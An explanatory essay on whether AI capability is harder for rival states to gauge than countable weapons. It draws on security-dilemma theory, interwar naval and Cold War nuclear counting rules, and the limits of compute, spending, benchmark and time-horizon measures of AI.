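# The opacity of AI capability compared with countable weapons

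## Why does it matter whether a rival's strength can be seen?

Some scholars of international relations argue that competition in AI, above all between the United States and China, is more dangerous than competition in ships or missiles because outsiders have difficulty knowing how capable a rival's AI systems are. They argue that a government that cannot measure its rival's strength will assume the worst and act accordingly. Others reply that AI development is unusually easy to watch.

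A warship takes years to build, and anyone who photographs the shipyard can estimate the ship's length and count its gun turrets long before it sails. An engineer can then work out, within limits, what the ship will be able to do. This makes a warship a countable weapon, meaning that an outside observer can establish its number and main features. A trained AI model is a file that fits on a few hard drives and can be copied exactly, and even its owner has to test it to find out what it can do.

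An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Training adjusts the weights, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model does its tasks well. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to compare models. The score depends partly on elicitation, which means drawing out what a trained model can do through prompting, tools, added computation or further training. It also depends on the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same weights can therefore score differently depending on who tests them, whereas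 a battleship's displacement stays the same whoever estimates it.

Even a state that stole a rival's model weights could not yet reliably work out the model's capabilities by inspecting them, as a naval architect can work out a ship's likely speed from its drawings. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that researchers still struggle to understand the inner workings of AI systems.

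### The security dilemma and the spiral

The term "security dilemma" comes from Herz (1950), *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. It describes a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Herz began with groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less safe and, in his words, "compels them to prepare for the worst". This can happen even if no group wants conquest. Herz's reasoning would also hold if every weapon were visible, because it rests on the groups never being able to feel entirely secure.

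In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explains when the dilemma is severe and when it barely matters. One of his examples is the German fleet before the First World War. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany built its navy as an instrument against Britain, but argued that the British overlooked how their own navy left Germany's colonies and trade vulnerable, whatever Britain intended.

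When such responses repeat between states that may each want only security, the result is a spiral. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser summarizes what Jervis called the spiral model, in which the interaction of states that seek only security can fuel competition and strain their political relations.

Jervis treats the security dilemma as a bet on what the other side will do, so it matters whether a state can see its rival's arms. He uses Rousseau's stag hunt as his model. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. For states, staying at the post means staying lightly armed. A state does best when everyone holds back, second best when it arms while the others hold back, third best when everyone arms, and worst when it holds back while its rival arms.

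Jervis gives only the ranking, but we can assign it illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If q is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) and arming is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is the better choice when q exceeds one half. If holding back alone would be a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, restraint is the better choice only when q exceeds seven eighths, so a government would have to be nearly sure that its rival will hold back.

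Jervis holds that this fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. He also says a state can avoid betting if it could survive a late start, because it can let the rival move first and respond to what it sees. Inspection helps in a similar way by giving warning. A state that plans an attack must also build the weapons for it first, which almost always takes a fair amount of time and is hard to disguise, so its neighbours can stay lightly armed until they see the weapons being built. The argument about AI depends heavily on that warning time. If a rival could acquire a decisive ability while nothing visible changed, governments would lose the warning and have to guess at q again.

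In Jervis's account, two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The second is distinguishability (Jervis writes "differentiation"), or how easily an observer can tell offensive from defensive uses of a technology. With AI, the line between military and civilian uses also matters. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds. Visibility is not one of the variables, but it interacts with them. Poor information does the most damage where attack has the advantage. Jervis expects wars to be short in that case, and a state then cannot safely wait for unambiguous evidence that the other is building new weapons.

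### Strength, purpose and the reasons to conceal them

A government can be unsure how strong a rival is or what the rival wants, and writing about AI often fails to separate the two. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Jervis for a dilemma that centres on ambiguity about the other side's "capabilities, intentions, or thresholds". When Jervis discusses weapons, though, the ambiguity is mostly about intentions. He asks whether a neighbour's tanks and forts reveal what the neighbour means to do with them, and he generally assumes that someone can see the tanks. For example, the quarrel he describes over the German fleet was about what the ships were for.

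The claim about AI is therefore more an extension of Jervis's argument than an application of it. It is plausible but needs its own argument, because not knowing a rival's strength could in principle make a government complacent as easily as afraid.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives part of the answer. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement that both would prefer to war. In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100, and either can instead choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each player is certain of winning, fighting looks worth $80 to both, and no split can give them that much. Even without certainty, no split will satisfy them once both put their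 own chance of winning above 70 percent.

Fearon argues that rivals don't simply share what they know because leaders have private information about their capabilities and their resolve (their willingness to fight), and can get a better deal by misrepresenting either. He therefore doesn't count ignorance alone as an explanation for war, and looks for the cause in whatever prevents disclosure. Resolve is a narrower concept than intentions. It is how much a state would sacrifice over the matter in dispute, which reveals little about its wider ambitions.

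AI fits this model imperfectly. Fearon assumes that leaders know their own strength and choose what to reveal. If developers themselves have to discover what a model can do, a government might be unable to inform its rival even if it wanted to. Fearon also denies that the security dilemma explains war by itself. He accepts that it may well foster arms races, but asks why two states caught in a spiral could not signal and bargain their way out. By his reasoning, AI's opacity might explain much of an expensive and hostile competition without explaining why it would lead to war.

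### The claim and its four links

Kreps writes mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields, but her point about measurement also applies to current AI. She writes that AI "lacks visible indicators, such as missile counts or deployments". Progress is embedded in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders have trouble assessing it. Observers could see and count nuclear hardware, whereas code is easy to copy or hide, and its owner can choose which parts to show. A state that opens its programme while its rival does not may end up at a disadvantage, so both have a reason to stay closed. She argues that states assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Unusually, she concludes that fast and reasonably transparent development would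 be safer than slow, opaque development.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and says existing assessments of what it can do are imprecise, unscientific and often wrong. Governments are therefore likely to disagree about the balance of power, and two sides might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

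They cite Fearon, among others, although he considers the route to war they describe and sets it aside. He grants that analysts in different countries may honestly disagree about how a new technology will perform in battle, but he reasons that fully rational states with the same information would reach the same estimate. Real governments fall short of that ideal, so his argument doesn't refute the worry. It does mean that logic alone cannot establish it, and that the evidence has to come from how governments have handled poor information.

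The claim has four links, and a break in any of them would weaken the conclusion. The sections that follow test each one.

1. *Outsiders could count warships and warheads.* Kreps's own history makes some trouble for this. She describes the years from 1945 to 1962 as a time when the United States and the Soviet Union operated under deep uncertainty, with repeated crises, and yet the weapons in question were largely of the kind that she calls countable. It may be that a weapon is only as countable as the observer's cameras and inspectors allow.

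2. *Outsiders cannot count AI capability, or gauge it in some other way.* Here too there is a partial reply in the same chapter. Kreps expects that tracking compute, auditing hardware and reading the energy use of data centres could let states verify a rival's development activity without intrusive inspection. If so, a good deal about an AI programme is visible after all, and what is in doubt is how much the visible part reveals about the rest.

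3. *Governments resolve the uncertainty upwards.* They engage in worst-case planning, which means preparing for the upper end of the estimates of a rival's strength instead of the most likely figure. Uncertainty does not always push that way. In Jervis's account of the 1930s, British leaders were predisposed to believe that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances, and read an ambiguous situation far too generously. Rendall and his co-authors suspect something similar about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people: policymakers with no concrete evidence of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That might make preventive war less likely, they think, while leaving states blind to the danger of losing control of the technology.

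4. *The response makes the rival less secure.* More arms on one side do not always threaten the other. Jervis's example is the missile-carrying submarine. Such missiles are a poor instrument for finding and destroying the other side's submarines, so when both sides rely on them, each can build as many as it likes and the other has no military need to match it. (He acknowledges the objection that third countries may read the numbers as a sign of power and will.) Land-based missiles are different, because one side's can destroy the other's in their silos, and neither side can then ignore what the other builds. Extra spending on AI could resemble either case, depending on what a government uses the models for and whether its rival can tell.

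## How were warships and warheads counted, and what did the counts miss?

The claim that AI is unusually opaque rests on a comparison with ships and missiles, which can be counted. Governments counted these weapons only after long arguments about what to count, and they settled on features that outsiders could check. Those features were sometimes poor guides to how a fleet or an arsenal would perform.

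### Tons and gun calibres

Between the world wars, naval negotiators measured a warship mainly by its displacement, the weight of water it pushes aside when afloat, which equals the ship's own weight. An observer can estimate displacement from a ship's length, breadth and depth in the water. Negotiators also used calibre, the width of a gun's barrel. They cared most about capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), which admirals regarded as the core of a navy's strength.

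When President Warren Harding called a naval conference in Washington in 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked the navy for a "Yardstick" to govern the negotiations. The navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, proposed that the United States and Britain should each build up to a million tons of capital ships and Japan to 600,000, as the historian William Braisted recounts in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991). Hughes proposed instead that all three stop building, which would leave them with fleets about half that size, in a ratio of 5:5:3. The 1922 treaty limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each, and it limited any new capital ship to 35,000 tons (official British text, FCDO, 1924).

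The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", which included crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel, so navies with long distances to cover could carry more fuel without adding to their counted tonnage. In 1927, five years after the signing, the British revealed that they had been measuring their ships in an older unit, the legend ton, and that their capital ships came to some 604,000 tons. The Americans were still learning how large the British battle fleet was, even though every ship was in plain view. Braisted notes that the British figure put the real ratio closer to 6:5:3.

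The General Board complained in 1925 that American battleships were inferior to British ones in gun range, speed and number, although the two fleets were supposed to be equal. It also thought that equal fleets would leave Britain stronger at sea, because Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships it could convert into cruisers. Bases mattered to Japan too, which accepted its lower ratio only after the United States promised to build no new fortifications west of Alaska, Hawaii and Panama. But *The American Fleet*, published in a New Zealand newspaper in January 1930, reported that the *Daily Telegraph*'s naval correspondent considered the American navy "vastly superior" to the British in everything except small cruisers.

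The treaty also shifted the competition to cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build. Time magazine observed in 1927 that this "limitation" had produced a new type of "super-cruiser". By then the British Empire was building thirteen of them, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had started two of the eight that Congress had authorized.

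### The yardstick of 1929

The three navies met at Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers as well, but the conference failed. The Americans, who had few overseas bases, wanted large, long-range cruisers with 8-inch guns. The British wanted many smaller ships to patrol their trade routes. They claimed at least seventy cruisers, or about 600,000 tons, twice what the General Board had recommended.

In April 1929 President Herbert Hoover told reporters that "tonnage does not represent the fighting strength of ships" and was only one of five or six factors (Hoover, *The President's News Conference*, 1929). The day before, his envoy Hugh Gibson had suggested at Geneva a new unit, "equivalent tonnage", with a formula that would allow for a ship's age, size and guns.

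Hoover's secretary of state, Henry Stimson, explained the formula that July in a telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*. A new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns would be the standard, and the negotiators would discount every other cruiser for age and smaller guns. Stimson left out armour and speed because, he wrote, they were "entirely relative to the other factors".

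The totals then depended on the discounts. Admiral Hilary Jones, the navy's leading authority on arms limitation, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because it fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60 percent of a new one, while the General Board said 50 percent. With both discounts applied, an old 7,500-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns is worth 7,500 × 0.96 × 0.6 = 4,320 tons using Jones's figure for age and 3,600 tons using the Board's. Over twenty such ships, the disagreement about age comes to 14,400 tons, which is more than the tonnage of a new heavy cruiser.

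Opinions on the guns differed far more. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, estimated that one large cruiser equalled between two and a half and four and a half small ones. Within the American navy, the two camps were judging different weapons. The General Board was considering an older 6-inch gun, while Admiral William Pratt, who favoured the lighter cruisers, had in mind a newer one that fired faster. Neither navy had battle experience with either kind of cruiser.

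The Board objected that the age and gun factors were subjective, since somebody had to choose the values. The Board and Jones both kept the values they had chosen from the British all summer. In a statement that a New Zealand newspaper printed as *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"*, Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, said that if naval experts from the different countries met to define a yardstick, "I personally should expect a failure to agree".

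By February 1930, at the London naval conference, Stimson was speaking of the yardstick's "futility". The negotiators gave up on weighing fighting strength and went back to a cruder measure that both sides could check. They split cruisers into two classes at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches and bargained over each class. The United States had entered the conference with plans for twenty-three heavy cruisers, according to Hansard (1930), the record of debates in the British Parliament. It accepted eighteen, and Britain accepted a limit of fifteen.

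Countries could evade even the cruder measures. Japan built its Mogami-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, which put them in the light class, but designed them to take 8-inch guns, which it fitted at the end of the 1930s. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when its standard displacement was nearly 42,000.

### Launchers and the warheads inside them

A nuclear warhead is small enough to keep in a bunker, and the nose cone hides it once it is on a missile. Launchers are easier to count, because a missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that takes a long time to dig, and a submarine's missile tubes are hard to conceal while the boat is being fitted out in a shipyard. Even so, silos and bombers were hard to count from outside the Soviet Union until the Americans had cameras overhead. American estimates were badly wrong in the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s, as British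 estimates of German shipbuilding had been in the naval scare of 1909. American reconnaissance satellites began returning film in 1960.

In 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreement on offensive missiles. It limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could see them. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors, and not to deliberately conceal things from them. These promises helped keep launchers countable.

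By then the launcher count was already becoming much less useful, because the number of warheads could multiply while the number of silos and tubes stayed the same. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads that could each hit a different target. In 1971 it began to deploy Poseidon, a submarine missile that usually carried about ten.

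SALT II, which the US and Soviet leaders signed in 1979 and the US Senate never approved, based its counts on what each side had tested. A long-range missile needs test flights, and the other side could follow those with radar and by intercepting the missile's radio signals. If either country had ever tested a type of missile with several independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The two sides also listed the largest number of warheads they had tested on each type and agreed not to exceed it. For the biggest Soviet missile, the SS-18, the number was ten. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for missiles with several, so the treaty counted them all as silos for missiles with several. This assumed the worst case, but both governments had accepted the assumption in writing, so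 neither had to guess how far the other would take it.

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, used the same kind of reasoning to limit total warheads. According to the State Department's text of the *START Treaty*, it counted each deployed missile and its launcher as one unit and capped the total weight that each side's missiles could carry at 3,600 metric tons. It assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, three for the Minuteman III, eight for the Trident II submarine missile and ten for the SS-18. START II, the *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* of 1993, would have cut the total of these "attributed" warheads first to between 3,800 and 4,250 and then to between 3,000 and 3,500, but it never came into force.

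### One force under New START's rules

New START, which took effect in 2011, came closest to counting the warheads themselves. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) lists three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. START I had assigned each missile type an agreed number of warheads, but New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects one warhead as it comes back through the atmosphere.

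Satellites could not supply that number, so the treaty relied on declarations and inspections. According to Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), the two governments told each other whenever they moved a nuclear weapon, and exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications over the life of the treaty. Inspectors also visited missile, bomber and submarine bases. At a missile base they could choose a missile, have its front end opened and count the re-entry vehicles, which were under covers that hid their design.

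Suppose a country has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with four each, and 60 bombers. That makes 700 deployed missiles and bombers, exactly the limit. The missiles carry 400 + 960 = 1,360 warheads. Each bomber counts as one warhead, so the official total is 1,420, which is 130 below the warhead limit. If each bomber can carry 16 weapons, the same force could deliver 2,320. If the country also loaded its missiles with as many warheads as START I attributed to the Minuteman III and the Trident II, the total would be 4,080.

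| The same force, counted four ways | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 400 | 240 | 60 | 700 |
| Warheads under New START | 400 | 960 | 60 | 1,420 |
| Bombers fully loaded | 400 | 960 | 960 | 2,320 |
| Missiles and bombers fully loaded | 1,200 | 1,920 | 960 | 4,080 |

There were reasons for the bomber rule, though it looks absurd. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so a count of loaded weapons would usually have been zero. Bombers are also slow, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack, and many strategists were content to let the rules favour them. But New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that the treaty might not reduce operational warheads at all. A country already at the low end of the range set by the previous treaty would have to remove only 150 weapons,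 less than nine percent, and the bomber rule could leave more than that uncounted.

### What the counts left out

The largest omission was warheads in storage. No treaty between Washington and Moscow has limited the total number of warheads. The US government said it had 3,748 in its stockpile in September 2023, more than twice the number New START let it deploy. Some stored warheads could go back onto missiles with room for more, which specialists call uploading. Robert Jervis's hopeful case, in which a state sees its neighbour building weapons in time to respond, fits uploading badly because the missiles and warheads already exist. Uploading would still take days or weeks for bombers and years for the whole force of land-based missiles. It is the closest nuclear parallel to the gains that developers can get from an AI model after its release.

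American estimates of the whole Soviet stockpile were far off. In 1992 a senior CIA official put the number of nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union at about 30,000, give or take 5,000. The next year Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said the stockpile had peaked in 1986 at about 45,000, some 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. Independent researchers have since lowered the estimate of the peak to around 40,000, and outsiders still cannot verify either figure. The best argument for counting launchers is that a warhead cannot reach another continent without a missile or an aircraft. American intelligence knew the number of Soviet long-range launchers fairly well, so the error in the warhead estimates probably mattered less than its size suggests.

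The counts also missed readiness. At Geneva in 1927 the British admiral John Jellicoe set aside 45 cruisers to protect trade and assumed that 12 of them would be refitting or refuelling at any moment. Launcher counts gave a missile submarine in port the same weight as one on patrol, although during the Cold War the Soviet navy usually kept only a small share of its missile submarines at sea, while the US Navy kept more than half of its fleet of them at sea.

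Ship counts did not measure the skill of the crews. In 1905 Russia sent eight battleships against a Japanese line of four battleships and eight armoured cruisers, and lost nearly the whole fleet at Tsushima, partly because its crews were badly trained and worn out after a seven-month voyage. Counts also missed defects in weapons, which sometimes even the owner did not know about. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep and often failed to explode. The navy had tested it so little that correcting the main faults took until late 1943. An enemy who had counted every torpedo correctly would have overestimated the American submarine force, as the Americans themselves did.

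### The counts since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Trump called the treaty a "badly negotiated deal" and said American experts should work on a new one, which the White House wanted to include China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), the arms-control specialists Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

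The talks seem to have gone nowhere. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions and that Washington had not been interested. A source told the paper that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in new proposals. In July, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, had blamed the treaty's end on the United States wanting to use what the report called its "breakaway" nuclear capability, by which he may have meant uploading. In November Sputnik published Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), which reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce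 nuclear risks. That statement of intent does not restore inspections at missile bases.

The United States can still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite. It can no longer check how many warheads sit on each missile, because that required Russia to report the numbers and allow inspections.

China has never accepted limits or inspections of this kind, so estimates of its forces show what outsiders can learn from sensors alone. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) gives the usual figures, about 600 warheads now and a Pentagon forecast of 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress put the stockpile in the low 600s in 2024 and kept the forecast. Only five years earlier, its estimate was in the low 200s.

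In 2021, outside researchers, including Lewis, found new Chinese missile fields in commercial satellite images. The fields hold about 320 silos, and in its 2025 report the Pentagon judged that China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of them. One hundred filled silos would hold 100 warheads if each missile carried one, and all 320 would hold 960 if each missile carried three. The images show how many silos there are, but estimating the number of missiles and warheads in them takes judgement and other intelligence.

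In December 2024 the Pentagon reported that China had more than 370 ships and submarines, the largest navy in the world by number, and projected that it would have 435 by 2030. The United States has fewer than 300, but they weigh more in total because its carriers and submarines are larger. Which navy is stronger depends on how much importance one gives to size, age, weapons and distance from home, and, as in 1929, there is no agreed yardstick for comparing navies.

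### How much of the countability belonged to the weapons?

Ships and missile silos could be counted partly because they are large, take a long time to build and stay in predictable places during construction. Long-range missiles also need test flights that others can track. A government can hide these things only at great expense. Size was not enough by itself, though. American analysts could count missile bases deep inside the Soviet Union with much confidence in 1967 but not in 1957, although the bases were no smaller then.

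Outsiders could learn how many warheads a missile carried from test flights, agreed counting rules and, under New START, inspections at the base. Without the agreement, the number becomes an estimate again, as it has for Russia. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons point to AI's "digital and difficult-to-detect nature". The contrast is fair for a missile silo but weaker for a warhead, which is also hard to detect. Governments still managed to count warheads for a while by letting each other inspect them.

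Nobody managed to count fighting strength. The yardstick was the most serious attempt, and it failed because the experts could not agree on how much weight to give a gun, even though the ships were visible and both governments wanted an agreement. People who say that AI capability cannot be counted usually mean something like fighting strength, but they compare it with the number of hulls or launchers. A launcher is more fairly compared with a data centre or a stock of chips.

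## Why is AI capability harder to measure than a fleet or an arsenal?

Analysts have used at least five measures to compare countries' strength in AI: the chips they own, the compute they put into training, the money they spend, their models' benchmark scores, and the length of the tasks their models can finish. An observer can in principle count the chips. Benchmark scores and task lengths more closely reflect what a model can do, but they depend much more on the choices of whoever measures them.

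### Chips and training compute

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so an analyst with enough access could count a country's supply. The number of chips limits how many models the country can train, how many experiments its researchers can do and how many copies of a finished model can run at once. But it is a much weaker guide to how good the models will be.

Chips also differ from one another, so analysts convert them into equivalents of a standard chip, often Nvidia's H100, much as the negotiators of 1929 tried to convert every cruiser into a standard cruiser. The conversion rate depends on what the chips are used for. Nvidia designed the H20 to sell in China under American export rules. By Nvidia's specifications, it does about 15 percent as many calculations per second as the H100 but exchanges data with its memory about 20 percent faster. Training depends mostly on calculation,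 while running a finished model is often limited by memory speed. Ten thousand H20s might therefore count as 1,500 H100s for training and 12,000 for running finished models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats it as a proxy for ability. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The proxy is reasonable because, as Rendall and colleagues note, developers have steadily improved performance for at least a decade by using more data and compute.

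Compute is only loosely linked to capability because developers also learn to get more ability out of the same compute, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. Over two years, the compute a developer needs would fall to an eighth of the original amount at the eight-month rate, nearly a third at fourteen months, and about a twenty-eighth at five. An analyst who knew exactly how much compute a rival had used, but had only this range to judge two years of progress in its methods, could misjudge the rival's effective compute by a factor of about eight.

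Ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order of capability. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, but GPT-5 scored higher on most benchmarks.

Compute is still useful for comparing countries whose methods are about equally good. Methods spread through published papers and through staff who change employers. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers and cheaply gain some of its ability. A lead in methods may therefore not last as long as a lead in chips.

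### Spending

Money is easier to add up than chips of different kinds, but the total depends on what is counted. Researchers affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projected that the capital spending of China's major technology companies in 2026 would be about one-eighth of the American figure, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. When they counted all AI-related spending, including $60 billion for training and running models, they estimated China's total at $220 billion, about a quarter of the United States' $840 billion.

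Neither ratio shows how much capability the money buys. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defence from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent because it had decided that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought. The higher figure implied a heavier burden on the Soviet economy, but not larger or stronger forces.

Researchers also disagree about how much spending explains recent progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR ruled out extra compute as the explanation and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up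 to Anthropic's use of its own models in research. But Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning, so outsiders cannot easily settle the question. If METR is right, budgets are becoming a poorer guide to how fast models improve.

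### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score is a more direct measure of ability than a budget because it records what a model did, but it is hard to know what ability the tasks represent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows a term from social science and calls capability a "construct", a theoretical quantity that researchers can't measure directly, as they can a person's height, and must infer from several tests. If a set of benchmarks measures mathematical reasoning, the scores should agree with each other and agree less with scores on tests of something else.

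Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, to 2,189. A language model screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522, which 29 expert reviewers checked by hand, keeping 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the ability its makers wanted to measure, the tasks they used to test it, how they scored the answers and what they claimed based on the results.

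Nearly every paper was weak in at least one of these areas. About a fifth did not define the ability being measured, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a lead of a few points was due to chance. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

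One example from Bean and colleagues is AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score does not predict how well a model will do with large numbers. The researchers recommend, among other things, that benchmark makers state exactly what they are measuring and keep some questions secret, so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

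The review by Bean and colleagues has its own weaknesses. One main reviewer judged most of the papers, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that were reviewed twice. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, some of which are influential. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their statement that assessments of AI are imprecise and often wrong, but it is better evidence for the imprecision than for the errors, because a benchmark with a vague definition may still rank models in the right order.

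Even a good benchmark can stop measuring progress once models solve nearly all of its problems. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems after an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the model later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

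The two scores come from slightly different tests, but the corrections cannot explain most of the jump. This took fourteen months, less time than a shipyard needed to build a treaty cruiser. The tier can no longer show how far one leading model is ahead of another, because a model that barely solves every problem gets the same score as a much stronger one.

### The length of a task

METR measures models by a different unit, the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which a model should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

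METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has each model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the strength of the model, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 percent chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂ t equals α/β. For a hypothetical model with α = 4 and β = 0.5, and with t in minutes, log₂ t is 8 and the horizon is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. At 80 percent the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂ t is about 5.2 and the horizon is about 37 minutes. The same model's horizon therefore depends heavily on how often it is allowed to fail. For many military jobs even 80 percent would be too low, but METR does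 not report a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

METR's time horizons measure the trend in AI capability more reliably than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

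Those human times are a weak point. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR took them from a very small and biased sample of people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's value instead. They also found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

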